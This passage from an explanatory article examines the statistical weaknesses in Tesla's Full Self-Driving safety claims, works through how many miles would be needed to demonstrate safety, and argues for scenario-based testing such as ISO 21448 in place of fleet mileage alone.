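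Even the split between highways and other roads is uncertain. Federal data do not divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars. A broad category such as "highway" can also hide large differences in risk between roads. According to the NTSB's Williston report, about 8,800 vehicles a day used the ten miles of US-27A around the crash site, and seven people died there in five years. That works out to roughly 4.4 deaths per 100 million miles, four times the national rate, though it is based on only four fatal crashes.

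The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new Tesla has. Tesla owners also tend to have higher incomes, and higher-income drivers typically crash less. Koopman argues that it is more useful to compare FSD with other Teslas that have the same safety features. On highways, that comparison reduces FSD's advantage from about 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, but its US average uses federal data on crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, including many without an airbag deployment. The senators' letter notes that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes instead. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports, citing the Reuters investigation, that Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. Adjusting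 the US average by that factor would raise it from 660,000 miles per crash to about 2 million. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives 2.2 million for Teslas driven manually with modern safety features, so the adjustment would remove most of the apparent gap between Teslas and other cars.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers a car into danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Gaps in telematics can leave other crashes out of the count altogether.

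### What remains after the corrections

Tesla's comparison of FSD with its own manually driven cars avoids several of these problems. EVwire reports 44.7 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD on highways in 2025 and 68.8 per cent fewer on arterial roads, the main through routes. The highway figure means that cars using FSD went 1.8 times as far between major collisions, the same advantage Koopman calculated.

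Drivers choose when to switch FSD on. They may drive themselves in heavy rain or through complicated roadworks, and FSD may hand back control in sun glare, in which case those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledged to European regulators that it could not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or scene complexity. It said readers should treat the results as "observational associations", not as estimates of what FSD caused. On its public website, Tesla calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable".

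Even a perfect comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If FSD fails to detect a parked fire truck and the driver brakes, the trip counts as a success for FSD. That is reasonable for judging whether a supervised system is safer than manual driving, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform when the driver is looking at a phone, as several drivers in the fatal crashes may have been.

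### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. If *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death, the probability of getting through *n* miles is *R*ⁿ. To have confidence *C* that the true rate is no worse than a benchmark, the cars must drive

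*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

miles without a death. For 95 per cent confidence and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, more than three times what Tesla had in 2016.

Those distances only show that a system is no worse than average. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the average rate.

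A small test fleet could not drive these distances, but Tesla's customers now can. Tesla North puts FSD use at 14.1 million miles a day in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, customers drive 275 million miles in 20 days and 8.8 billion in less than two years. Tesla could therefore estimate how often people die in crashes with FSD on. Koopman notes that Tesla does not report deaths separately because, Tesla says, its automatic crash reports do not record whether anyone was hurt. He replies that Tesla must already report known deaths to NHTSA and could use its own insurance records to estimate the rate.

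Tesla also updates the software often, so the billions of miles cover many versions. A new version may correct one failure and introduce another. The total reflects the versions' average performance, and a company that wanted the same statistical confidence in the latest version would have to start counting again.

### A scene met once in 50 million miles

A low average death rate can also hide a situation in which the system always fails. A hypothetical system might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary driving, less than half the national rate. Once every 50 million miles, it meets a kind of obstacle it never brakes for, and it crashes. One in five of these crashes kills someone.

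The rare scene causes two crashes per 100 million miles, which add 0.4 deaths and bring the total to 0.9. That rate is still 17 per cent below the national average of 1.09, even though the system has never handled the obstacle correctly.

Now suppose that drivers notice the obstacle and brake nine times out of ten. The scene then causes one death every 2.5 billion miles, and the total death rate falls to 0.54. That rate looks excellent, even though the software still misses the obstacle every time. Since this fault can't be found from the death rate, a company would have to examine the cases in which the driver braked and the car did not.

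Ordinary test driving would probably miss the obstacle too. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in Europe, and the chance of meeting the obstacle over that distance is 1.6 per cent. A fleet that drove 130 million miles would meet it two or three times on average, with a 7 per cent chance of never meeting it.

### Were these scenes new to the system?

A system that learns from examples may fail when the mix of scenes it meets in use differs from the mix used to build and test it, which engineers call distribution shift. If *p*(*x*) is how often a car meets scene *x* and *e*(*x*) is its chance of failing there, its average failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all scenes. A highway test estimates this sum for highways. On a road with crossings, *p*(*x*) is much higher for crossing trucks, so a weakness that hardly affected the test result can become deadly.

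By this definition, a shift occurred at Williston and Delray Beach. But Tesla's software helped create it by allowing drivers to use Autopilot on roads outside the conditions in the manual. Engineers already knew about such scenes, but the camera's classifier was trained on the rear ends of vehicles, so its training data didn't cover them.

A 2011 report on braking research sponsored by NHTSA listed the tests for crossing vehicles, left turns across traffic, and collisions with poles and trees as not validated. The researchers thought braking for crossing vehicles was unlikely to reach the market soon. By 2016, BMW's manual for the 7 Series said that the car's cruise control did not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual was less specific. It listed some situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle and added that the features could fail "for many other reasons".

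A system may mishandle a scene because its data had no examples of it, because its designers knew about the scene but left it out of the design, or because the software detected the scene but discounted it. More examples may fix missing data, while a scene left out of the design calls for new functions or limits on where the system operates. When the software discounts what it detects, the problem is how much evidence it requires before it acts.

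| Crash type | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing trailers at Williston and Delray Beach | Known but left out of the design | The 2011 research had identified the problem, and Tesla said it had not designed its braking for cross traffic |
| Crash attenuator at Mountain View | Known but left out of the design | Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect one |
| Fire truck at Culver City | Probably detected but discounted | A parked truck returns a radar echo, but it resembles roadside clutter |
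| Vehicles with flashing lights at night | Possibly absent from the data | Other companies' detectors improved after training on images with flashes |
| Sun glare, fog and dust | Known, with an inadequate safeguard | Tesla had software to detect poor visibility, but it missed common conditions or warned too late |

The crossing trailers were also partly a case of missing data, though the classifier's training images reflected the system's purpose of preventing rear-end crashes. Adding pictures of trailers would have helped the camera, but the radar would have had the same difficulty, and both sensors would still have had to agree.

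Culver City is the least certain entry in the table because the camera may have failed to recognise the truck. Ford's BlueCruise is a clearer example of discounting, because Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at highway speeds, even when the sensors had detected them.

The entry on flashing lights is also uncertain, because Tesla's own training images may have included many police cars at night. Glare and fog fit the scheme badly, because more examples can train software to recognise a foggy image but cannot show it a vehicle that the fog has hidden.

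The 2023 crash near Warrenton cannot yet be categorised because the public accounts do not show what the car recognised or how early.

### Testing scenes instead of miles

In scenario-based testing, engineers list dangerous scenes and then put the car into each one. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, sets out a way of doing this for the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The Williston crash fits this description well, since NHTSA found no malfunction.

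The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones. A crossing truck was a known hazard before Tesla released Autopilot. Even if no sensor of the time could solve the problem, the method would have required Tesla to decide how to handle it, and Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads with crossings.

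Testing a scene directly takes far less driving than waiting for it to occur on the road. If a car brakes correctly for a crossing trailer in each of 59 independent test runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions. A fleet that met a crossing trailer once every 50 million miles would have to drive almost 3 billion miles to meet 59 of them.

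A test result holds only for the conditions tested. A car that stops for a truck at noon might not stop when the sun is behind the truck. In simulation, engineers can vary the truck's speed, angle and height, as well as the light and weather, across thousands of runs, and concentrate on combinations that bring the car close to a crash. They can then weight each result by how often that combination occurs on real roads. But a simulated camera image may lack the flaw that causes the failure, such as flare inside the lens.

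Feldman and colleagues showed in 2025 experiments with flashing emergency lights that a simple physical test can find this kind of failure. Finding it from fleet mileage would have been slow, because a crash into a police car does not by itself reveal whether the lights, the angle or the darkness caused it.

Tesla has also looked for warning signs that are more common than crashes, and reports 74 to 84 per cent fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manual driving. That suggests fewer close calls with obstacles the car can detect. But emergency braking does not activate for an obstacle the car has not detected, so the Williston crash would not have added to the count. To find such failures, Tesla would need to look for moments when the driver braked or steered sharply and the software did not respond.

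In their June 2026 letter, the senators asked NHTSA to require mileage by road type and operating conditions, along with reports of incidents that did not end in a crash. NHTSA had described its current reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies' safety. The senators listed incidents such as sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles, but did not mention drivers having to brake for something the software had missed.
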